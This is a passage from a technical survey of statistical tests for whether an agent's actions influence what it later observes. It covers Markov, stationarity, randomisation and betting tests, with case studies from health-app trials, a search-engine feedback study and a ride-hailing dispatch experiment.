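If the state is complete, the earlier step adds no information about the later one once the steps between them are known, so the average should be near zero. The tests repeat this calculation for many distances and features and take the largest average in absolute value. They set the threshold by simulation, as Shah and Peters do for several variables. The 2020 test makes its predictions with random forests, while the 2023 test trains a model that generates possible observations.

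Shi applied both tests to eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each observation was a person's blood glucose, calorie intake and exercise over the past hour, and each action was their insulin dose. Both tests rejected the Markov property when the state covered one, two or three hours, but neither did when it covered four. The p-values were 0.003 and 0.030 for three hours, and 0.097 and 0.240 for four.

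An analyst who wants to know whether insulin affects glucose should therefore include at least four hours of history in the state. Because that history includes past doses, the outcome to test is the next glucose reading, not the whole next state. Four hours may not be enough, though, because the 2020 test's p-values stayed between 0.066 and 0.103 for every longer history up to ten hours, and with more patients the test might have rejected some of those histories too.

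A log can pass a Markov test and still be confounded. In the umbrella example, each day's forecast is independent of the day before. Yesterday's umbrella and weather then don't help predict tomorrow's, so the Markov property holds even if the log leaves out the forecast. The test can detect a missing variable only if that variable's influence on the log lasts several steps.

### Testing whether the environment changes

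The test in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* estimates the long-run value of each action under the best policy, separately from the data before and after every candidate time. It averages the absolute differences over the states and actions in the log, then multiplies the average by

√(share of the log before × share after).

The test gives less weight to times near either end, where one of the estimates uses little data. The statistic is the largest result over all candidate times, and the threshold comes from adding simulated noise to the estimates. In simulations with 25 or 100 subjects and 100 steps each, the false-alarm rate stayed under control in every setting. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones.

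The paper applies the test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed doctors in their first year of training in the United States. Each week for 26 weeks, an app sent each intern suggestions for physical activity with probability 1/4. The state was the intern's average steps, sleep and mood that week, plus the previous week's steps. The paper tests for changes in the first 22 weeks, separately for three specialties. For 211 interns in paediatrics and 125 in family practice, many p-values were close to 1, partly because of how the method combines p-values. For 141 interns in emergency medicine, the p-values fell fairly steadily over time, which hints at a change.

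A rejection doesn't always matter for a test of influence on the next state. An analyst running that test needs to know whether the transitions changed, but the values depend on both rewards and transitions, so a change in rewards alone can lead to a rejection. In half of the simulated settings, only the rewards changed.

*A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Shi and Wu, 2023) bases its test on a model of the environment instead. The test statistic is doubly robust, meaning it combines two estimates so that errors in one affect the result less. In simulations, the test controlled false alarms and had high power, especially when the state had many variables.

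Papadopoulos and Psannis used a simpler check, the KPSS test, which examines one series at a time. It keeps a running total of the series' deviations from its average and rejects stationarity if the total moves too far from zero. After they dropped the early rounds, 95.7% of the series from the one-learner social dilemma passed, but only 56.8% of those from the race did.

They also tried using KPSS to decide which data to trust. Each seed of the race had six series. Among seeds where at least five series passed, the false-alarm rate was 6.4%, which is compatible with the intended rate, but only 22 of the 100 seeds met this requirement. Requiring at least four gave a rate of 9.5%. KPSS results can't be compared between games, because even fewer series passed in the four-learner social dilemma than in the race, yet the false-alarm rate was lower in the dilemma.

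### An order for the checks

The Markov tests for a complete state assume a stationary environment, and the change-point test for stationarity assumes a complete state. If the environment drifts, old observations help show when the current step occurred, so a Markov test can reject even when the state is complete. A slowly changing variable missing from the log can also look like drift. It makes sense to deal with drift first, because an analyst can limit it by using a shorter stretch of the log, whereas a missing variable affects every stretch.

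1. **Check coverage and power.** Count how often the agent took each action in each kind of state. Then add artificial effects of the smallest size that matters to a copy of the log. If the test rarely finds them, a negative result on the real log will mean little.
2. **Look for drift.** Plot the frequency of the actions and of the next states over time, and run a stationarity test. If only the policy changed, carry on. If the environment changed too, use the most recent stable stretch or plan to shuffle within blocks.
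3. **Test the Markov property within a stable stretch.** Add earlier observations and actions to the state until the test stops rejecting, but leave the record of past actions out of the outcome.
4. **Choose a null model that keeps everything except the influence.** Blocks should be short compared with the drift, and shifts should be longer than the period in which an effect could appear. If there are many runs, re-pair them whole.
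5. **Measure the false-alarm rate.** Apply the complete procedure to data without influence, such as the actions of one run with the states of another if the agent ignored the state. Otherwise, simulate logs in which the agent still responds to the state and the environment drifts as it did in the real log, but the actions do nothing. This takes many repetitions: 12 rejections in 200 trials are compatible with any true rate from 3.5% to 10.2%.
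6. **Run the test on the real log.** If the rate in step 5 was too high, return to step 2 before looking at this result, since an analyst who already knows the p-value may be tempted to pick the remedy that preserves it.

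## Tests when the actions were randomised

Some agents choose each action at random and record the probability they used. The HeartSteps software, for example, decides at random whether to send a suggestion. Because the choice is random and its probability is known, variables missing from the log can't confound the action's effect. The tests in this section therefore don't need a complete state, constant transition probabilities or an accurate model of the environment.

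### Redrawing the actions

A randomisation test compares the real log with copies in which only the actions differ:

1. Choose a statistic that is large when states seem to respond to actions, and compute it from the log.
2. Keep the recorded states, redraw every action with the probabilities the agent used, and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat step 2 M times.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of redraws with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

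Suppose a coin flip decides whether a heater runs on each of eight cold nights. The room is warm on the four mornings after the heater ran and cold on the other four. The test statistic is the number of nights that match, meaning the heater ran and the morning was warm, or it didn't run and the morning was cold. Here all eight match. If the heater has no effect, the morning temperatures would have been the same whatever the coin flips, and only one of the 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences of flips would match all eight. The exact p-value is therefore 1/256, or about 0.004. If we instead redraw the sequence at random 999 times, we expect about four redraws to match all eight mornings. Four such redraws plus the observed sequence give p = 5/1,000.

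The test works because of how the probability of a log factorises. If the states ignore the actions, that probability is

[μ(s₁) ∏ₜ Q(sₜ₊₁|sₜ)] × [∏ₜ π(aₜ | s₁,…,sₜ, a₁,…,aₜ₋₁)],

where μ is the starting distribution, Q gives the transition probabilities that all actions share, and π is the logging policy. No action appears in the first bracket. Given the states, the real actions therefore follow the second bracket, and so do the redraws. With 999 redraws, the real sequence is one of 1,000 draws from the same distribution, so the chance that it ranks among the top 50 is at most 5%. Ties only make a rejection less likely. The argument still holds if the next state depends on all earlier states or if the environment changes over time.

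The 1 in the formula counts the real sequence. Without it, an analyst using 20 redraws would get a p-value of at most 0.05 whenever no more than one redraw gave a larger statistic, which happens by chance 2/21 = 9.5% of the time.

Redrawing the actions also prevents the false alarms from drift described in the previous section. The redrawn actions follow the same exploration schedule as the real ones, so on average they have the same association with an unconnected agent's moves.

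If the policy depends on past actions, the analyst needs the policy itself as well as the logged probabilities, because each redraw changes the probabilities of later actions. In HeartSteps, the analyst must also recompute the dosage variable after each redraw, keeping only the other variables fixed.

The choice of statistic affects the test's power but not its false-alarm rate. A good choice is the product of the errors in predicting the action and the next state, as in the generalised covariance measure, with the logged probability as the prediction of the action. A poor prediction of the next state then only reduces power.

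The recorded probabilities have to be right. Errors in them raise the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions of the whole action sequence, a bound quoted in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, 2022). If software sends prompts with probability 0.51 but records 0.50, this distance is 0.01 for one decision and about 0.17 for 450. For a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the bound after 450 decisions is therefore 22%, although with most test statistics the actual rate would be much lower.

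If the policy is deterministic, redrawing the actions reproduces the logged ones, so every copy is identical to the real log and p is always 1. This is the correct result for the thermostat that never departs from its rule.

### Policies that learn from rewards

The analyst can't redraw the actions for this test when the policy learns from rewards that depend on the action. Autonomy allows such rewards because it concerns only the states. Suppose an app sends a first prompt with probability 0.5, then a second with probability 0.9 if the user walks and 0.1 otherwise. If a redraw removes the first prompt, the analyst doesn't know whether the user would have walked, or therefore which probability to use for the second.

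Keeping the logged probability doesn't solve the problem. If this user walks exactly when prompted, the app logs 0.9 only if it sent the first prompt, so a redraw that omits that prompt but keeps the 0.9 could never have occurred.

If the reward is a function of the recorded states, it stays fixed under the null and the problem does not arise. Otherwise, the analyst can test the stronger hypothesis that neither states nor rewards respond to actions, and hold both fixed. But rejecting that hypothesis may show only that prompts affect the immediate reward, as they would in a contextual bandit. If the policy updates once a night, the analyst can instead test each day separately and combine the p-values.

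*Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) extends the test to hypotheses about only some of the actions. Suppose an app can send a walking message, a stretching message or nothing, and the analyst wants to know whether the two messages differ in their effects. The redraws may swap one message for the other but must not change the steps where the app sent nothing. But the policy might have been less likely to send nothing at those steps if the earlier messages had been different, so some redraws are more plausible than others.

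They solve this by weighting the sequences. If the analyst chooses between the two messages by coin flip, each sequence's weight is proportional to the probability that the policy would have produced it. Suppose these probabilities are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 3 for the real sequence, the first redraw and the second redraw, and only the second redraw has a statistic at least as large as the real sequence's. Then p = (4 + 3)/8 = 0.875, compared with 2/3 without weights.

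An unweighted test is valid for the autonomous null, the hypothesis that no action affects the next state, if the analyst redraws the actions by running the policy again along the recorded states. The weights in Nair and Janson's test are then all equal. Nair and Janson say that earlier, unweighted tests don't apply when actions can affect later states, but the autonomous null rules out such effects.

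Analysts can also shuffle the order of the steps, which can give the test power even when the policy is deterministic. If each state is independent of the past and the probabilities stay constant, they can use any order. If today's state affects tomorrow's, as with the weather, they can use only orders that preserve the structure of the transitions.

### Betting on one step at a time

A sequential test never has to redraw the past, so it works for a policy that learns from rewards. Let A be 1 or 0, let p be the logged probability that A = 1, and let S' be the next state. At each step, the analyst computes

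1 + c g(S')(A − p)

and multiplies together the factors from all steps so far. The function g gives each next state a number between −1 and 1, and c is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the size and direction of the bet. The analyst may choose both using everything in the log up to the current state, but must fix them before seeing the action and the next state. Since A − p is also between −1 and 1, the factor is never negative.

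If the environment is autonomous, S' is independent of A given the past, so the expected value of g(S')(A − p) is the expected value of g(S') times that of A − p. The expected value of A − p is zero because A equals 1 with probability p. Each factor in the product therefore has an expected value of 1 given the past, so the product also has an expected value of 1.

Suppose the analyst stops as soon as the product reaches 20, and let q be the chance that this ever happens. The expected value at the stopping time is at most 1, as in any fair game where the player can't go into debt. It is also at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The analyst can therefore check after every step and stop at any time while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

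In the earlier support desk example, let g = 1 if the next queue is long and g = −1 if it is short, with c = 0.5. This is a bet that action 1 makes long queues more likely. The probability of action 1 changes as the software learns.

| Step | p | Action | Next queue | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Long | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | Short | 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.30 | 1.625 |
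| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | Short | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | Long | 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15 | 1.495 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | Long | 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 | 0.97 |

The game is fair because the factor averages 1, as step 2 shows. Given a short next queue, the factor is 0.80 if the software chose action 1, which has probability 0.6, and 1.30 otherwise, so the average is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 1.30 = 1.

A bet in the right direction can still be too large. Suppose p stays at 0.5 and, as in the earlier counts, action 1 makes a short queue long 42% of the time and action 0 does 30% of the time. The bet then wins on 56% of visits to the short queue. With c = 0.5, each win multiplies the product by 1.25 and each loss by 0.75, so its logarithm falls by about 0.002 per visit on average. With c = 0.24, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.0072 per visit, so it takes about 415 visits to reach log 20 ≈ 3.0.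 An analyst who doesn't know the size or direction of the effect can run several values of c, positive and negative, and average their products. The average also has an expected value of 1.

Grünwald and colleagues give a more general factor that works with any number of actions:

h(A,S') / Σₐ p(a) h(a,S'),

where h is any positive function that the analyst fixes in advance. Setting h = 1 + c g(S')(A − p) makes the denominator 1 and gives the formula above. They note that the probabilities may depend on past data, as in clinical trials that adapt to patients' responses. The tests by Turner and colleagues from an earlier section needed blocks with a fixed number of observations per action, but here the logged probability makes blocks unnecessary.

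*Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (2022) uses a different bet. At each step, the test draws a dummy action from the same distribution as the real one and bets that the real action will predict the outcome better. If actions have no effect, the two are interchangeable, so the bet is fair.

With the best possible h, the logarithm of the product grows on average by the conditional mutual information, I(S';A|S), at each step. For the short queue that is 0.0078 per visit, so the product takes about 380 visits to reach 20. Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* that no test can be much faster. For data from a Markov chain, any sequential test that is sure to eventually detect a real effect needs, on average, at least log(1/α) divided by an information measure, minus a constant, where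 α is the false-alarm rate. For the autonomous null, that measure is I(S';A|S), whether or not the log records the action probabilities. Recording them therefore protects against false alarms but does little to speed up detection by the best possible test.

The test uses only the next state. To look for an effect two steps later, the analyst can bet on every second action and apply g to the state two steps after it. If the analyst bet on every action, the bets would overlap and their product would no longer be a fair game.

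### How long effects last

In *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, Bojinov and Shephard (2017) developed randomisation tests for a single unit observed over time, such as one market or one user. Part of their motivation was a hedge fund that randomly assigned trades to human traders or computer algorithms. Their statistic divides each outcome by the probability of the action taken, reverses the sign if the action was 0, and averages the results. For example, an outcome of 3 after action 1, taken with probability 0.6, becomes 3/0.6 = 5, and an outcome of 2 after action 0, taken with probability 0.4, becomes −2/0.4 = −5.

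This average is an unbiased estimate of the immediate effect. A lagged version compares outcomes by the action taken several steps earlier, so it could detect prompts that lower engagement later by irritating the user now, even if nobody recorded the irritation.

Bojinov and Shephard distinguish two null hypotheses. Under the sharp null, no sequence of actions would have changed any outcome, so the analyst can redraw all the actions and the test is exact. Under the weaker null, the effects need only average to zero, so a prompt could raise activity on some days and lower it equally on others. The outcomes under other actions are then unknown, so the test relies on a normal approximation for long series and an upper bound on the variance. An analyst who wants to know whether an environment is autonomous should test the sharp null.

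Rejecting the sharp null with a lagged statistic doesn't show that effects last as long as the lag, because the sharp null also excludes immediate effects. A test of duration needs a null that allows short-lived effects. Such tests come from switchback experiments, in which a company randomly chooses a policy for a whole market in each block of time.

In *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, Liu and Zhong (2026) describe a ride-hailing platform that flips a coin for each block of 1,000 requests to decide whether to charge $2 or $2.20 per mile. To test whether a fare's effects last longer than 200 requests, they group the blocks into pairs, called sections. They skip the first 200 requests of the second section and check whether the outcomes of requests 2,201 to 4,000 are related to the fare for requests 1,001 to 2,000. If effects last no longer than 200 requests, that fare can't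 have affected those outcomes, so the analyst can redraw it while keeping the outcomes and all other fares fixed. The test does the same for the third and fourth sections, the fifth and sixth, and so on.

The number of randomised fares limits how small the p-value can be, however many requests there are. An experiment with 20,000 requests has 20 blocks and ten sections, so the test redraws only five fares, which have 32 possible combinations. The smallest possible p-value in a one-sided test is 1/32, or about 3.1%. In a two-sided test, reversing all five fares gives a statistic of the same size, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%, and the test can never reject at the 5% level. Redrawing six fares, which requires 24 blocks, would make rejection possible.

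Liu and Zhong test the hypothesis that effects last no longer than a given number of requests. They start with the shortest duration and try longer ones until they can't reject the hypothesis. If they reject it for 100 and 200 requests but not for 400, they can conclude with 95% confidence that effects last longer than 200. The procedure needs no correction for multiple tests because the tests run in order, so any false rejection requires one at the shortest duration for which the hypothesis is true. It gives only a lower limit, so stopping at 400 doesn't show that effects end by then. In their simulations, the test had the most power when effects continued just past the duration under test and less when they appeared only after a longer delay.

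In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) run two experiments, each designed for a different maximum duration of effects, and compare the estimated effects of keeping the new policy on permanently. If effects end within the shorter duration, both experiments estimate the same quantity. This method requires two suitable experiments, whereas Liu and Zhong's test can use a single existing log.

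A company may also want to know whether always using the new policy differs from never using it. The null hypothesis that these two don't differ doesn't determine the outcomes under a mixture of the policies, so Liu and Zhong use only sections in which one policy happened to run throughout, and redraw the policy for each section as a whole. They need at least five such sections to reject at the 5% level. In one simulated setting, with 300 blocks and effects assumed to last up to 5,000 requests, each section contained six blocks and the chance of fewer than five usable sections was 98%. An agent that flips a coin at every step would almost never produce usable sections, since even ten identical actions in a row have a probability of only 1/512.

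Both switchback tests assume that the action chosen for each block does not depend on earlier outcomes. Most agents respond to the state, so a different early action could have changed the later ones, and the analyst can't redraw the early action while keeping the later ones fixed. The tests therefore suit logs from a period of pure exploration or a schedule drawn in advance.

### Finding controllable variables with random actions

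Liu and colleagues, whose example of a hidden cause and a distractor appeared earlier, use random actions to find which parts of the state respond. Their 2026 method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, needs control of the agent for a short time, so an analyst with only an old log can't use it unless the log happens to contain the right kinds of runs. It works as follows:

1. Collect 80 runs of 200 steps under a baseline policy, by default a wave-like pattern of actions with some randomness and a weak response to the state.
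2. Collect another 80 runs in which every action is uniformly random.
3. For each variable in each run, compute the average absolute change over one, five and ten steps.
4. Compare the two sets of runs with a Welch t-test, which allows unequal variances. Multiply the smallest of the variable's three p-values by three.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% and mark each variable as controllable or not.

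An exogenous variable behaves the same way in both sets of runs, whatever hidden causes influence the baseline actions. The result is a yes-or-no mask that a learning agent can use to ignore the variables it can't affect.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk, with 5 to 24 real variables each. They added 6, 50 or 100 distractors that the agent couldn't affect. Some were plain noise, some imitated the statistics of real variables, and some drifted during a run, as rewards often do. Across 12 combinations of task and distractors, precision and recall both averaged about 0.95. Precision was at least 0.93 in all but one combination, where it was 0.86. Recall was 1.00 in most combinations but fell to between 0.85 and 0.92 for the walker and 0.75 for a one-legged hopper, some of whose variables responded only weakly to the agent's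 actions.

They then trained agents for 300,000 steps using different sets of variables. The table shows average rewards over five training runs. The mutual information method ranks variables by their statistical dependence on the actions, and the researchers gave it the number of real variables as an input.

| Task | Real variables | Distractors | All variables | Mutual information | Random-action mask | Real variables only |
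|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 17 | 6 | 508 | 161 | 429 | 472 |
| Walker | 24 | 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Walker | 24 | 100 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| Cheetah | 17 | 100 | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
| Reacher | 6 | 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Finger | 9 | 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |

The mask helped most when distractors greatly outnumbered real variables. With only six distractors, agents that used all the variables did about as well as agents that used the mask, or better, on the walker and cheetah tasks. On the reacher task, which has six real variables, they scored 748, compared with 939 for agents that used the mask. Training runs often vary enough to produce differences of less than about 100 points.

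A separate study tested partly controlled variables, each a weighted mixture of a component that responded to the agent's actions and one that didn't. With 160 runs of 200 steps, the method found all the variables once the weight on the responsive component reached about 5%. Liu and colleagues describe this as about 5% of the variance, but if the two components vary equally, a weight of 5% accounts for only 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.3% of it. The method is probably this sensitive because it measures changes between steps, and the uncontrolled component changed slowly. The study covered only two tasks.

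Measuring changes also misses some variables that actions affect. The researchers added variables whose average level responded to actions but whose changes between steps did not. The default method found at most 7% of these on any task. With an added test of the average level, it found all of them, but precision fell by a few points in some settings.

The false discovery rate was also 8.7%, above the intended 5%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to dependence between the variables. A stricter correction that allows for any dependence brought the rate to zero and lowered recall by only two points. But keeping the original correction and replacing the t-test with a comparison of whole distributions also reduced the rate, to 5.4%, so the t-test may have been part of the problem.

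### Whether a passive log would have been enough

Liu and colleagues argue that observational data can't identify what an agent controls when distractors and actions share hidden causes. The main benchmark doesn't test this, because its distractors and actions share no hidden causes. Something else must therefore explain the poor results of observational methods on that benchmark.

One such method ranks variables by how much they help to recover the action from observations before and after it. On the reacher task with 50 distractors, two of the six variables it chose were distractors, and the agent's reward was 28 instead of 929. The method therefore left out two real variables, and their absence is a likelier cause of the low reward than the presence of the distractors, which the researchers blame. With 100 distractors, the random-action mask included about one distractor and all six real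 variables, and the agent's reward was still 907.

A further experiment does test the claim. It has four conditions, in which a hidden, slowly changing process influences the baseline actions, 12 extra distractors, both or neither. The table gives F₁, which combines precision and recall, averaged over three tasks.

| Method | Neither | Actions only | Distractors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
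| Random-action mask | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recovering the action | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Mutual information | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity of a learned model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Only the last column has confounding. Simple mutual information does almost as well as random probing when there is no confounding, so observational statistics can work in that case. In the last column, it accepts most of the confounded distractors on the walker and cheetah tasks. Confounding explains only part of its decline, since it already falls from 0.92 to 0.72 when the hidden process affects only the actions. Perhaps the process makes the actions more persistent, so they correlate with slow distractors by chance, as unrelated series did in the previous section.

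The two methods in the bottom rows do badly in every column, so we can learn little about confounding from their failures. Conditional mutual information is the right quantity to measure when the log contains the full state, but the small neural network used here evidently estimated it poorly.

The claim therefore holds when a lasting hidden cause affects both the actions and the distractors, and the log contains neither that cause nor the probabilities of randomly drawn actions. A log in which the state fully determines the action is just as uninformative, even if nothing is hidden. But if the software drew its actions at random and recorded the probabilities, an analyst can test for influence without a new experiment. The 80 runs with uniformly random actions are such a log. A randomisation test could use them alone, and it could detect effects that the comparison with the baseline misses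 because both policies happen to move a variable by the same amount.

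## Findings from deployed systems

Researchers have studied a search engine, several health apps, a ride-hailing platform and hospital treatment to see whether a system's outputs change what it later observes. These cases differ mainly in how random the actions were. Software randomised the apps' messages, the ride-hailing platform followed a fixed schedule, and doctors chose treatments using their own judgement.

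### Adding noise to a search engine's predictions

Suppose a search engine uses a classifier to estimate whether a page is news, and features the pages with high estimates. More people then click on those pages. If the classifier uses clicks as evidence that a page is news, its next estimates for those pages rise. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published a prediction.

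A correlation between today's and tomorrow's predictions is not evidence of feedback, because most news pages are still news the next day. The researchers therefore propose adding a small random number ν to each published prediction. They estimate feedback by the slope

β̂ = cov(next prediction, ν) / var(ν).

If raising today's published prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β, the slope of tomorrow's prediction on the noise is centred on β. Only feedback can link the noise to tomorrow's prediction, so the engineers don't need to know how the feedback arises.

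The standard error of the slope is the standard deviation of the next prediction, divided by the standard deviation of the noise and by √n. Engineers can reduce it by first predicting tomorrow's value from today's, then using only the error in place of tomorrow's value. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the scale on which the classifier adds up its evidence, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise of that size typically moves a 50% prediction by about 2.5 percentage points. With 50,000 predictions, the standard error is 0.022, so a slope of about 0.06 is detectable with 80% power.

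Feedback may also follow a curve, or jump where a prediction triggers another part of the system. Wager and colleagues' general method fits a feedback function f by comparing f at the noisy prediction with its average over the noise. This comparison depends only on differences in f, so the method can't detect feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount.

The pilot study used a real classifier from a search engine, but the feedback was artificial. The team took about 100,000 records from old log files, used half to train the classifier, and simulated five time periods with the other half. They generated the feedback with about six invented rules, such as raising a feature at the next step if it was already high and the published prediction was above 50%. With noise of 0.1, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, although the researchers had specified where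 to look for a jump. The pilot therefore shows that the method can work on realistic data, but not whether the search engine had any feedback of its own.

A live test would also miss some effects. The classifier adds up weighted features, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. The method doesn't measure the clicks a featured page takes from other pages, because it compares each page's next prediction with that page's own noise.

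### Walking prompts and the next half hour

HeartSteps randomised its real actions. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports its first trial, which had 44 participants, 37 of whom appear in later analyses. Some suggestions encouraged walking and others encouraged breaks from long periods of sitting. The table shows how many more steps participants took in the 30 minutes after a suggestion than the average of 253 they took without one.

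| Suggestion | Average over six weeks | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Any | +35 (14%, p = 0.06) | +167 (66%, p < 0.01) |
| Walking | +59 (24%, p = 0.02) | +271 (107%, p < 0.01) |
| Interrupt sitting | No detectable effect | – |

*The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* also compares the two kinds of half hour separately for each week and finds the same pattern, so the decline doesn't depend on assuming that the effect falls linearly.

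Tiredness from recent prompts is one possible cause, and the dosage variable from the first section is a way to measure it. But with five decisions a day and a factor of 0.95, a prompt's contribution to dosage halves in less than three days. If the software prompts at a constant rate, average dosage is within 10% of its long-run level after about ten days. Any decline in weeks five and six must therefore have another cause, such as fading novelty or a kind of tiredness that builds up more slowly.

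### Dosage in place of a planning model

Liao and colleagues nevertheless used dosage to represent all delayed effects in the next version of the algorithm. Because a full planning model needs more data than one user provides, theirs assumes that prompts change only dosage. The user's context and availability at each decision time are independent draws from fixed distributions, whatever the software did before. The algorithm works as follows:

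1. Each night, update the estimated immediate benefit of a prompt in each context.
2. For each dosage level, calculate the expected future reward after sending a prompt and after sending nothing. The discounted difference is the delayed cost of a prompt. This calculation combines data from the first trial with the user's own.
3. At each decision time the next day, calculate the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds the delayed cost. Send a prompt with that probability, but never less than 0.1 or more than 0.8.

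If the delayed effect is zero, the algorithm is an ordinary bandit method. It estimates the size of a delayed effect whose form the designers chose in advance, so using it in a trial doesn't test whether that form is right.

The log is still suitable for such a test because every decision has some randomness. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes the later trial, in which 91 users also received prompts with fixed probabilities for a week before the learning algorithm took over.

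The model's assumption that prompts don't affect the context is doubtful, because the context includes how much the person uses the app, and prompts probably affect that. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial of another app, for people with high blood pressure. The software randomised 287 participants at 187,517 decision times and sent a notification at a quarter of those times. Notifications about diet, which encouraged people to look up foods in the app, nearly doubled app use within the hour. The researchers chose this outcome after planning the trial, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.81 to 2.10, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

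Notifications about activity had no detectable effect on steps in the next hour (estimated ratio 1.01, interval 0.98 to 1.04). If the average HeartSteps increase of 14% applied to the first half hour and there was no effect in the second, steps over the hour would rise by about 7%, which is outside this interval. But the two results may be compatible, because most of a six-month trial comes after the point at which the HeartSteps effect had faded.

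### The search for lasting effects

Testing whether a prompt changes behaviour weeks later is much harder. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) uses the first HeartSteps trial to test this. The outcome is a person's average daily steps in week six, and the treatments are the prompts at the 175 decision times before that week. The trial therefore has thousands of random decisions but only one outcome per person.

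By a rough calculation, a test of the average effect with 37 people would have 80% power only if each prompt added about 150 steps to every day of week six. This assumes that the software sends a prompt 30% of the time, so the number of prompts a person receives in 175 decisions has a standard deviation of about 6, and that daily steps in week six have a standard deviation of 2,000 between people. The measured immediate effect of a prompt was a single increase of 35 steps. Qian's finding that early prompts matter more than late ones comes from the same small trial, so it is only weak evidence for a lasting effect.

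The size of a lasting effect also depends on how often the software sends prompts. In another of Qian's examples, each prompt improves the final outcome by β, but each pair of consecutive prompts reduces it by α because people find them a burden. If the software sends prompts with probability p, the average effect of one more prompt in the middle of the trial is β − 2αp. With β = 10 and α = 8, this is 5.2 when p is 0.3 and 0.4 when p is 0.6. Two trials with the same people could therefore correctly find different effects if they sent prompts at different rates.

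Other trials have found changes over months but no immediate effect. In the blood pressure trial, participants with the full app became more active than the control group, although single notifications had no detectable effect on steps. *Optimizing just-in-time adaptive interventions for interpersonal distress* examines short phone-based tasks such as mindfulness exercises. These had no significant effect by the next questionnaire, although the original trial had found fewer symptoms by the end. Effects that build up gradually could explain both results, but so could the rest of the app in the first case and people's expectation of getting better in the second.

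A trial can test for lasting effects more directly by randomising people instead of single prompts. *Role of Tailored Timing and Frequency Prompts* compares health care workers who took an online course on recovering from stress with others who took the course and also received tailored text messages. The trial followed them for six months, and the groups did not differ significantly in stress, anxiety, depression or well-being. This doesn't support the idea that prompts improve results in the long run, though it doesn't rule out an effect.

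### Dispatching drivers

When a ride-hailing platform assigns a driver to a passenger, it also determines where that driver will be for the next order. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) develops a test for experiments in which such effects matter.

In a simulated example, a coin flip decides each action, and an action of 1 raises the next state by 0.1. Half of each state carries over to the next step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the outcome is the state itself. With 500 steps, the usual t-test comparing outcomes under the two actions detected the effect 4% of the time, because it used the outcome from before the action took effect. The new test detected it 73% of the time. A simpler one-sided regression test of the next state on the action and the current state would do about as well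 here, with a power of about 72%.

The real experiment ran in one city for two weeks in December. The old rule gave orders only to drivers who had finished their previous trip, while the new rule could choose a nearby driver who had almost finished. The platform switched between the rules every half hour. The state consisted of the number of requests, the time drivers spent online, and a measure of how well supply matched demand. The outcome was the drivers' total income.

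For each rule, the test estimates the total income that would follow if the platform used that rule permanently, with each half hour counting 0.6 times as much as the one before. It approximates this total, called the value of the state, by a polynomial in the state. The coefficients are chosen so that, on average, the value of the current state equals current income plus 0.6 times the value of the next state. The test then compares the two rules. The first two hours have 87% of the weight, so the "long-term" effect in this experiment is mostly the effect on income within two hours.

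Shi and colleagues tested the difference at the end of each day from day 7, with thresholds that kept the overall false-alarm rate near 5%. On day 12 they concluded that the new rule raised drivers' income, by almost 2%. An ordinary t-test on the experiment's data gave a p-value of 0.18. As a check, they applied their test to two weeks in November when the platform had used the old rule throughout, and found no difference.

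The researchers attribute the t-test's failure to the rule's effect on where drivers are later. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Their test looks for a difference in total income, so it can also reject the null hypothesis when the whole gain is immediate. It can also be more powerful than a t-test for other reasons. In another of their simulations, which had no delayed effects, it detected the difference 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the t-test.

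The fixed schedule adds to the uncertainty because every half hour under the new rule came straight after one under the old rule. Suppose the new rule raises income by 1% immediately and by another 1% in the next half hour. Income is then 1% higher in every half hour, so a simple comparison of the two rules shows no difference, even though using the new rule permanently would raise income by 2%. Separating the two effects requires the recorded state, and works only if the delayed effect acts entirely through that state. A day also has an even number of half hours, so strict alternation gives each time of day the same rule every day. If 8:00 always has the old rule and 8:30 the new one, an ordinary difference between those times can look like an effect of the rule. The November data make a large difference of this kind less likely, but a single run isn't enough to measure a false-alarm rate.

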